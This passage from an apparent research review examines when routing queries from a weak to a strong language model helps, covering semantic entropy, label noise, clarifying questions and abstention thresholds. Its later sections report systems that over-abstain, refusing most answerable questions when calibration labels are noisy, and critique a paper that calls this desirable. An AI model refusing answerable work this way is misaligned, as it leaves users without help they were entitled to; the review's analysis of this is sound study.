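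On QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, the check was almost uncorrelated with the gain from escalating (−0.03), and the router gained less per unit of extra cost than the strong model alone.

These results don't show how many unsolvable queries the router recognised. The unsolvable class can also include questions with a faulty answer key. According to one passage, for example, green tea is steamed right after picking. The weak model answered "steamed", but the key listed "prune it", so a strong model that read the passage correctly would also be marked wrong.

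### Semantic entropy and three targets

Pishehvar and colleagues tested how well a weak model's uncertainty predicts useful escalations. Their main signal is a simplified form of semantic entropy. The weak model answers the query k times with some randomness, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If f is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ f log f,

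summed over the groups. Dividing by log k gives a scale from 0 to 1. Ten identical answers score 0, ten that split 7–2–1 score 0.35, and ten different answers score 1.

The grouping step can separate responses that give the same answer. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several responses correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. None entailed the others, so the entropy reached its maximum. Extracting the final answer from each response before grouping fixed this.

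They then scored the signal against three targets on 250 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The weak model was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, the strong model was Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and k was 10.

| What the entropy should predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The weak model is wrong | 0.871 |
| The weak model is wrong and the strong model is right | 0.734 |
| The strong model is wrong | 0.639 |

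The weak model got 157 problems wrong. The strong model solved 50 of these, and both models failed on the other 107, which is 42.8% of the whole set. The weak model's uncertainty can be just as high on a problem that neither model can solve as on one that the strong model can.

Even a perfect detector of weak-model errors would have an AUROC of only 0.73 for useful escalations if it gave all 157 errors the same high score. Semantic entropy achieved about the same. To do much better, a router needs some information about which errors the strong model can correct.

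Pishehvar and colleagues consider it unfair to judge a signal by how well it predicts useful escalation when it is computed without any information about the strong model, but useful escalation is still what matters to an operator.

They also checked whether semantic entropy only measures how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, it predicted the weak model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A score based on the number of digits and operations in the question did about as well (0.839 and 0.830) without running a model. On GSM8K, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution had an AUROC of only 0.649, so semantic entropy added information there.

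### What the router escalated

Pishehvar and colleagues report two rates for the escalated queries. The harmful rate is the share that the weak model had right and the strong model got wrong. The wasted rate is the share that the weak model had right, whatever the strong model answered. Neither rate counts queries that both models fail, which were the largest group. Their published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the number of queries of each type:

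| Queries escalated | Only strong model right | Both wrong | Both right | Only weak model right | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 14 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 0.424 |
| 92 | 34 | 50 | 6 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 141 | 45 | 77 | 13 | 6 | 0.528 |
| 193 | 50 | 103 | 26 | 14 | 0.516 |
| 250 | 50 | 107 | 71 | 22 | 0.484 |

The router escalated 141 times, with a wasted rate of 13.5%, but 96 of those escalations (68%) didn't correct an answer. The other 32% did, compared with the 20% that would have done so if the router had escalated at random.

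The strong model corrected 33% of the 43 queries with the highest entropy, compared with 41% of the next 49. This fits the pattern in which escalation helps most at medium difficulty, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Selective escalation also beat using the strong model for every query, with an accuracy of 0.528 against 0.484. Of the 109 queries the router did not escalate, 16 were answered correctly by only the weak model and 5 by only the strong model. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the router, because 141 was the best of the reported escalation counts and the weak model's answer was the most common of ten samples.

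The share of problems that both models got wrong may also be too high. An accuracy of 48.4% is low for a 12-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and the experiment cut responses off at 256 tokens, which may have stopped some solutions before the final answer.

*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) counts vain escalations in a different system, which escalates from a simple document search to a more resource-intensive one that follows links between documents. The system escalated 72.2% of queries, and 56% of these benefited. Escalating at random would have done about as well, because 57.7% of all queries would have benefited.

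### Checking the headroom first

Pishehvar and colleagues recommend measuring the headroom, the most accuracy that any router could add to the strong model's, before spending money on testing a router. An ideal router gets a query right whenever at least one of the two models does, so the headroom is the share of queries that only the weak model gets right. The headroom was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.1 on the artificial arithmetic problems.

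On PopQA, a set of factual questions about obscure subjects, a small preliminary sample showed no headroom. The strong model answered 28% of the questions correctly and the weak model 12%, while both failed on 72%. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that PopQA was the wrong benchmark for studying escalation and did not test it further.

A router can still lower cost when there is no headroom for higher accuracy. On these figures, an ideal router would match the strong model's accuracy while escalating only 16% of queries, but those queries are hard to identify. Even if a router escalated every question that the weak model got wrong, the strong model would correct only 18% of them.

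Headroom estimates can also include luck. Suppose each of two models has an independent 50% chance of answering a query correctly. At least one will be right 75% of the time, but a router that has to pick a model before seeing any answers can't be right more than 50% of the time. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) estimated this gap from 30 answers per question by each of 11 models. If the models' answers are independent, the gap is 0.37 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.54 on the harder math problems in MATH-500, and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A router that sees the weak model's answers first, like Pishehvar and colleagues', can close some of this gap if it can tell which answers are right.

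### The cost of asking ten times

Semantic entropy requires k answers from the weak model on every query, including those the router keeps. Let one weak answer cost 1 unit, one strong answer γ units, and let r be the share of queries escalated. The router's average cost is then

k + rγ,

while always using the strong model costs γ. The router is cheaper only if γ > k/(1 − r).

Pishehvar and colleagues set γ at 12, the ratio of the two models' parameter counts. With k = 10 and r = 0.56, the router costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per query, 39% more than always using the strong model. It would save money only if an answer from the strong model cost more than about 23 times as much as one from the weak model.

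In a new set of runs, semantic entropy predicted the weak model's errors about as well with five answers (an AUROC of 0.865) as with ten (0.862), but worse with three (0.791). With five answers and 55% escalation, the router cost 11.6 units and reached an accuracy of 0.520. Combining semantic entropy with token probabilities gave an accuracy of 0.508 at 40% escalation and a cost of 9.8 units. Both were cheaper and more accurate than the strong model alone, which cost 12 units and reached an accuracy of 0.484.

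Real price ratios may be less favourable. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol. If answers are equally long and the router escalates 30% of queries, generating even three Sol answers per query brings the average cost to 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 times that of a single Sol answer, compared with 4 times for always using Astra.

Routers can also avoid repeated sampling. Pishehvar and colleagues stored the outcomes of 150 past queries and judged each new query by the most similar ones. At 56% escalation, this method used only 6.8 units per query, but its AUROC for weak-model errors was just 0.607. A trained probe of the weak model's internal state raised the AUROC for useful escalations from 0.733 to 0.895. However, that test used only 26 artificial arithmetic problems, where a probe may detect little more than how hard the question looks.

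### Does the same happen with stronger models?

Chuang and colleagues tested many more combinations of models and datasets, and a later version of their benchmark covers over 5,000 settings. They found that small models come close to large ones on the queries they are most confident about. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where the smaller model was most confident. This suggests that keeping a small model's confident answers is fairly safe, but not that escalating the other queries is worthwhile.

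They also found that the spread of confidence scores depends mainly on the weak model and the scoring method, and hardly at all on the dataset. An operator can therefore set a threshold before seeing data from a new task. But the router will escalate about the same share of queries on every task, even one where the strong model does no better than the weak one.

The weak models in both studies have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested 26 recent models on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They measured a query's difficulty by the share of models that failed it. They then escalated one fifth of the queries at a time from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Accuracy was 6.3 percentage points lower when they escalated the hardest fifth than when they escalated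 the next-hardest fifth.

A standard model of test scores predicts this pattern. It gives a language model of ability θ a 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)) chance of correctly answering a query of difficulty d. If the weak model's ability is 0 and the strong model's is 2, the strong model is 46 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at a difficulty of 1, halfway between the two abilities, but only 4 points more likely at a difficulty of 5.

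The formula has no term for label noise. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question is random and the models guess independently, about half of them will be marked right. The question then appears moderately difficult, so the formula can predict a large gain from escalation when the true gain is zero.

When the cheap model is very good, most escalations are bound to be in vain. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 at 4% of the cost, so escalating 100 random queries would produce a net gain of fewer than two correct answers. None of the six commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested beat a random choice between these two models at the same average cost. In 13 of the 14 configurations, the router did significantly worse. These results don't measure vain escalation alone, because the routers chose among different sets of models, many of them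 poor value.

Wang and colleagues argue that escalating the hardest queries isn't wasteful, because users would rather have the more capable model attempt a question even if both models fail. A strong model's failed attempt could indeed be more useful than a weak model's, and right-or-wrong marking would not measure the difference. They acknowledge that they are making a judgment about what users want, and they make this preference for the stronger model an optional part of their proposed evaluation.

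### Queries that defeat every model

The share of queries that no model can answer varies widely between studies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems it counted were solved by none of the 67 frontier models it examined. On GPQA-Diamond, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models compared.

We can infer little from those figures about a router with two models. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so if 52 models guessed independently, the chance that all of them would miss a question is about one in three million. At least one model would nearly always guess correctly, but a router can't identify that model in advance.

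The share of queries that no model answers correctly is higher with fewer models. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 queries and used a language model to grade the answers. For 17.0% of the queries, no answer was graded fully correct. The share was zero on two programming benchmarks, 20.5% on MMLU (a test of knowledge in many subjects) and 27.3% on ShareGPT (a collection of user conversations).

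Some of these failures come from the test itself. The experiment cut off 65% of responses on MMLU, and the judge often marked down answers that had chosen the correct option. For the largest model, checking the chosen option against the answer key raised its measured accuracy from 58.3% to 82.1%. In the PopQA experiment, the first grading method used only the last sentence of each response and put the strong model's accuracy at 12% instead of 28%.

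ShareGPT has no answer key, and many conversational requests have no single right answer. A low grade on a ShareGPT response may therefore reflect the judge's taste rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. An operator who relied on these grades could pay for a stronger model to fix answers that people wouldn't consider failures.

### Unstable routing labels

A routing label records which model should handle a query, and developers often base it on a single answer from each model. Like Diff-01's targets, such labels are noisy even when the correct answer is fixed, because each model's answers to the same query vary.

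Suppose the weak model answers a query correctly 50% of the time and the strong model 70%, independently. The true gain from escalating is 20 percentage points, but if each model answers once, the strong model does better in only 35% of trials. The weak model does better in 15%, and in the other 50% both are right or both are wrong.

In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this instability with six models, most of them much larger than Gemma 3 1B. They rewrote each query in five ways and collected five answers to each version. The preferred model changed between samples for 97.0% of GPQA queries, 64.5% of MATH-500 queries and 66.5% of queries from DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic.

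The rates are high partly because there were six models to choose from and 25 observations of each. When several models are about equally good, one different answer can change which ranks first, even if the choice hardly matters. The trained routers' performance is a better measure of the damage, and the instability affected that too. Lai, Hu and colleagues trained 100 routers on different single samples of the same data, and the routers' test performance varied noticeably.

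*Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* (ICML 2026) builds routing labels by repeating the evaluation with several prompt wordings and several answers per wording. On GPQA with Qwen2.5 models, these labels reduced the router's regret compared with single-answer labels. Repeating the evaluation measures how reliably each model matches the answer key, but not whether people would agree with the key.

### Genuinely ambiguous queries

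There is much less evidence on queries with no single right answer. Peale and colleagues note that studies of language model routing rarely distinguish label noise from missing knowledge and usually just compare accuracy with cost.

Research on detecting ambiguity comes closest to answering this question. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* proposes a score that is consistently higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones on AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. But this tests whether the score detects ambiguity, not whether a router that uses it escalates in vain less often.

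Semantic entropy may be unreliable here because it can be high when a question has several valid answers and the model gives all of them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that scores based on grouping answers by meaning predict errors less well on such questions. Mutual information, which is supposed to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, did very poorly on AmbigQA.

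A model's answers can change with the wording of a question even when the question isn't ambiguous. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides a model's uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in generation, and estimates the first by rewording the prompt. In its example, the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on a particular date in 1993 gets an input uncertainty of 0.72. The question asks for one specific musical, so the model's answers may change with the wording because it doesn't know the fact. A router that treated this as label noise would not escalate the query, even though a stronger model might answer it.

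Counting the escalations wasted on label noise requires several people's independent answers to each question, as well as both models' answers. On GSM8K, nearly all the wasted escalations are probably due to the models, because school mathematics problems rarely have disputed answers. Label noise could account for a much larger share on requests such as moderating comments or interpreting a contract, where competent people often disagree.

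## What should happen to a query too noisy to answer?

Abstaining is useful only if what happens next is better than a guess. In the decision tree, the penalty β stands for everything that follows when neither model answers, including the user's wait, a colleague's time and any later mistake. There are four main fallbacks, and they remove different kinds of noise:

| Fallback | Noise it can remove | Example |
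|---|---|---|
| Return the label probabilities | None | 63% of annotators chose entailment and 35% neutral |
| Ask the user | Ambiguity about what the user wants | Georgia the state or Georgia the country |
| Get better input | Noise from missing detail | The uncropped photograph |
| Human review | Noise from facts the reviewer can find out | Whether a patient takes blood thinners |

Returning probabilities lets users decide how much each kind of error matters, though it does not reduce the noise. A moderator who learns that 40% of people find a comment toxic might hide it on a children's site and leave it up elsewhere.

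None of the four options makes people agree. If annotators split 60/40 over a comment, a reviewer who sees only the comment adds one more opinion from the same split. A reviewer with the authority to decide the matter can still settle it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) recommends human review when a model is confident but a text has several valid readings, because stakeholders may disagree, not because the model is probably wrong. If the text is clear and the model is unsure, the paper recommends more training data.

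In some tasks, abstaining is the correct final answer. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model fill in product attributes or report that the listing supported no valid value. After fine-tuning, 88% of its abstentions were correct, compared with 39% for a 235-billion-parameter model. Their most cost-efficient router kept the small model's abstentions and escalated only its doubtful values.

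### How a clarifying answer changes the calculation

A user's reply becomes part of the input. If z is the reply, the irreducible loss under error counting changes from 1 − max_y q(y | x) to the average over replies of

1 − max_y q(y | x, z),

which is never larger. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings with different answers. No model can be right more than half the time, so IL is 0.50. Once the user picks a reading, IL is zero. If the weak model then knows the answer 60% of the time, it has an expected loss of 0.40, all of it reducible.

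If the escalation fee α is 0.10, escalating without asking first costs 0.60. Asking first and then escalating costs κ + 0.10, where κ is the cost of asking. Other fallbacks cost β = 0.35, so asking first is the best choice if κ is below 0.25.

### Experiments with clarifying questions

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous questions and a simulated user who had one reading in mind. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the results were:

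| Approach | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Conversation length | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 1.90 | 63.5% |
| Ask if entropy over readings is high | 0.86 | 1.85 | 62.0% |
| Ask whenever the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 4.20 | 59.8% |
| Instructions refined from past mistakes | 0.68 | 2.10 | 64.7% |

Asking whenever a question was ambiguous also lowered accuracy on database queries, from 66.2% to 61.7%, but raised it slightly on chart-making, from 69.5% to 70.1%. However, the simulated user corrected wrong assumptions and let the model try again, so a bad guess did little harm. Asking would probably do better where the first answer is final.

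Every question in that test was ambiguous, so it couldn't measure how often a model asks for clarification of clear questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used PACIFIC, a dataset about financial tables where 16% of the questions are ambiguous. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for asking for clarification of ambiguous questions and penalised it for failing to ask, or for asking when the question was clear. A second reward measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The score below is F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

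| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuned, never asks | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Trained when and how to ask | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

More than half of the improvement over answering directly came from fine-tuning, before the model asked any questions. Even after training, about 60% of its questions would be about queries that were already clear, because clear queries are much more common.

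In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 reports of software problems and made each model question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% over working without them. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. The simulated user could also say which files needed changing, information a real user may not have.

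*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but without explicit instructions they seldom seek clarification when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less often. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will ask on its own.

Detecting ambiguity isn't enough reason to ask the user for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people don't commonly ask when wording is ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity seemed to be deliberate, to keep the conversation short. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a useful question concerns something that affects the result and that a typical user can answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trained a model to ask informative questions, which raised agents'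 success rate by 3.7% on average while adding 0.3 steps.

### Matching the response to the uncertainty

Asking the user is the wrong fallback when the missing fact is in a database. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 events in simulated customer-service tasks. The missing information was about the outside world, such as a booking's status or an airline's rules, in 89.1% of them, and was something the user had to supply in the other 10.9%.

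One router samples several interpretations of the user's goal, predicts the agent's next action under each, and then applies the entropy split used for ensembles, with interpretations in place of models. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If they lead to the same action but it's still uncertain whether that action is right, the agent looks up the facts. Disagreement counts as aleatoric uncertainty here, although in an ensemble of models it counts as epistemic.

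The agent completed 17.4% of tasks without help, 22.9% when it could only look things up, 25.2% when it could only ask, and 28.2% with the router. The test had 165 tasks, so the router's 3-point lead over asking alone could be due to chance.

*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to robotics and vision. In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a cube when its sensors were noisy, the cube had twice the expected mass, or both. The system treated abnormal sensor readings as aleatoric uncertainty and responded by taking new readings. It treated unexpected movement as epistemic uncertainty and made the arm act more gently. The comparison system used both responses whenever either signal was high.

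| Controller | Noisy sensors | Heavier cube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Combined trigger | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate triggers | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With the heavier cube, the combined trigger did worse than no intervention. The size of the gains also depends on an unrealistic sensor correction. The system averaged five fresh readings of the simulator's true state, which a real robot can't access.

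For tracking pedestrians in video, the same group's controller chose among five detectors with 3.2 to 68.2 million parameters. It switched to a larger detector when epistemic uncertainty rose, but not for blur alone. The controller used 58.2% less computation than always running the largest detector, and its detection quality stayed within 0.4% of that detector's. A controller that used one combined score used 44.6% less.

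*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, an earlier paper from the group, uses a stricter rule that escalates only if epistemic uncertainty is high and aleatoric uncertainty is low. In the decision tree, requiring low aleatoric uncertainty makes sense only if the system can abstain. A tracker that has to process every frame should escalate whenever the reducible loss exceeds the fee, however noisy the frame is.

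### Choosing items for expert labels

Human review can also supply labels that improve later forecasts. Lail treats a language model's forecast as evidence worth a certain number of human labels, and uses a Bayesian regression on existing labels to estimate that number. If the forecast and the labels so far are together worth n labels, and m(y) is the resulting probability of label y, one more label reduces the expected squared error by

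(1 − Σ m(y)²)/(n + 1)².

On ChaosNLI, a forecast was worth about five labels. For an item split evenly between two answers, the next label is therefore worth 0.5/6² = 0.014 if nobody has labelled it and 0.5/16² = 0.002 if ten people have. Entropy is the same in both cases, so ranking items by entropy doesn't put the unlabelled item first, even though an expert's label would be more useful there.

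Lail's 83% advantage over entropy is weaker than it looks. Entropy was a weak baseline, removing 8.2 units of error when choosing items at random removed 8.3. The 83% figure also came from an exploratory ranking by mutual information. In the planned comparison, ranking items by the formula above removed 12.7 units, but its lead over entropy was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 9.4.

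### Setting the penalty

The penalty β should equal the loss from using the best available fallback, including any remaining errors. If one short reply from the user settles the question, β is low. If the fallback is a reviewer who sees the same input, β has to include the reviewer's chance of error. For a coin-flip label, β is 0.50 plus the reviewer's fee, so review is worse than guessing unless the reviewer's decision is taken as the correct label. A fixed β suits fallbacks whose loss doesn't depend on how noisy the query is, such as telling the user that the system can't answer.

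An operator who can't quantify the harm of leaving a query unanswered can instead set a maximum error rate for answered queries. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to find the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within this limit, with a margin for sampling error.

An error budget limits only the average error rate, so whether a user gets an answer depends on what other users are asking. Suppose 80% of queries have a 2% chance of error and 20% have a 40% chance. Answering every query gives a 9.6% error rate, which is within a 10% budget (ignoring the margin), although Chow's rule would reject the harder queries at any β below 0.40. If the harder queries grow to 30% of traffic, the error rate reaches 13.4% and the system has to refuse some of them.

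Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested such a shift in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. When hard questions rose from a third of the test to half, a threshold chosen on the old mix broke the 10% budget in 47% of trials with the model Qwen3-4B.

### Abstaining too much because of bad labels

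Mistakes in the calibration labels can make a system abstain far too often. Salem and colleagues flipped some of these labels at random and kept the budget at 10%:

| Labels flipped | Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.849 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.830 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 0.566 | 0.028 |
| 10% | 0.085 | 0.002 |

The first row matches their results for a single threshold, not for the group-specific method that they propose.

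The collapse occurs because, with 10% of labels flipped, even a model that is never wrong appears wrong 10% of the time, which leaves no room in the error budget for real errors or the safety margin. The system can answer only in trials where few of the flipped labels happen to be on its confident answers.

Salem and colleagues call this behaviour highly desirable, because bad labels make the system abstain rather than answer wrongly. But Qwen3-4B gets 87.4% of these questions right if it answers them all. With 10% of labels flipped, it would have been right on about 86% of the questions the system refused.

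Label noise can also cause errors when the abstention penalty is fixed. In the earlier five-group example, answering the mildly noisy queries had a loss of 0.32, and abstaining had a penalty of 0.35. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are flipped, the apparent loss from answering rises to 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.356, and the router wrongly abstains. If the labels instead record real disagreement, the higher loss is real and abstaining is right. Having a careful annotator recheck a sample of labels can help an operator distinguish the two cases.

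### Who bears the cost

A common objection to abstaining is that it just moves the work to users. Clarifying questions also have a less visible drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three recommendations each for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Two of the three broke a stated requirement. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing the recommendations.

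The people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted errors more often in the parts the questions had covered. However, the experiment fixed the number of errors in advance, so it could not test whether asking questions prevents them. If it prevents enough errors in practice, users could still be better off overall.

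Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. Salem and colleagues warn that, under a common error budget, a group for which the model is less accurate will get fewer answers. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group to keep its errors within the budget. With Qwen3-4B, this cut the error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, but it also cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 47.8%. A single threshold set to answer equally few questions protected the worst-off group about as well, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. Their measure of harm also ignores unanswered questions, so refusing to answer any of a group's questions counts as no harm to that group.

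Those groups were levels of question difficulty. Mansoori and colleagues found similar unevenness across kinds of data. A single threshold would escalate about 14% of yes-or-no attributes and 48% of text attributes. Neither study measured how often different groups of people were refused an answer.

Separate thresholds could even make things worse where label quality differs. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions in each of two dialects, but 10% of the calibration labels for one dialect are mistaken. That dialect's apparent error rate is 14%, so a 10% limit on errors forces the system to refuse many questions from that dialect's speakers, although the model is equally accurate in both.

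Answering every query isn't necessarily fairer, because the group with the higher error rate then gets more wrong answers. Whether it is worse to answer or refuse depends on the fallback. If a person answers promptly after a refusal, that may be better service than the model's guess, but if no other help follows, refusing is worse for anyone who could have used an imperfect answer. Salem and colleagues advise operators to monitor the share of queries answered in each group as well as the error rate. To judge the fallback, an operator would also need to record how long each group waits and how often the problem gets solved.
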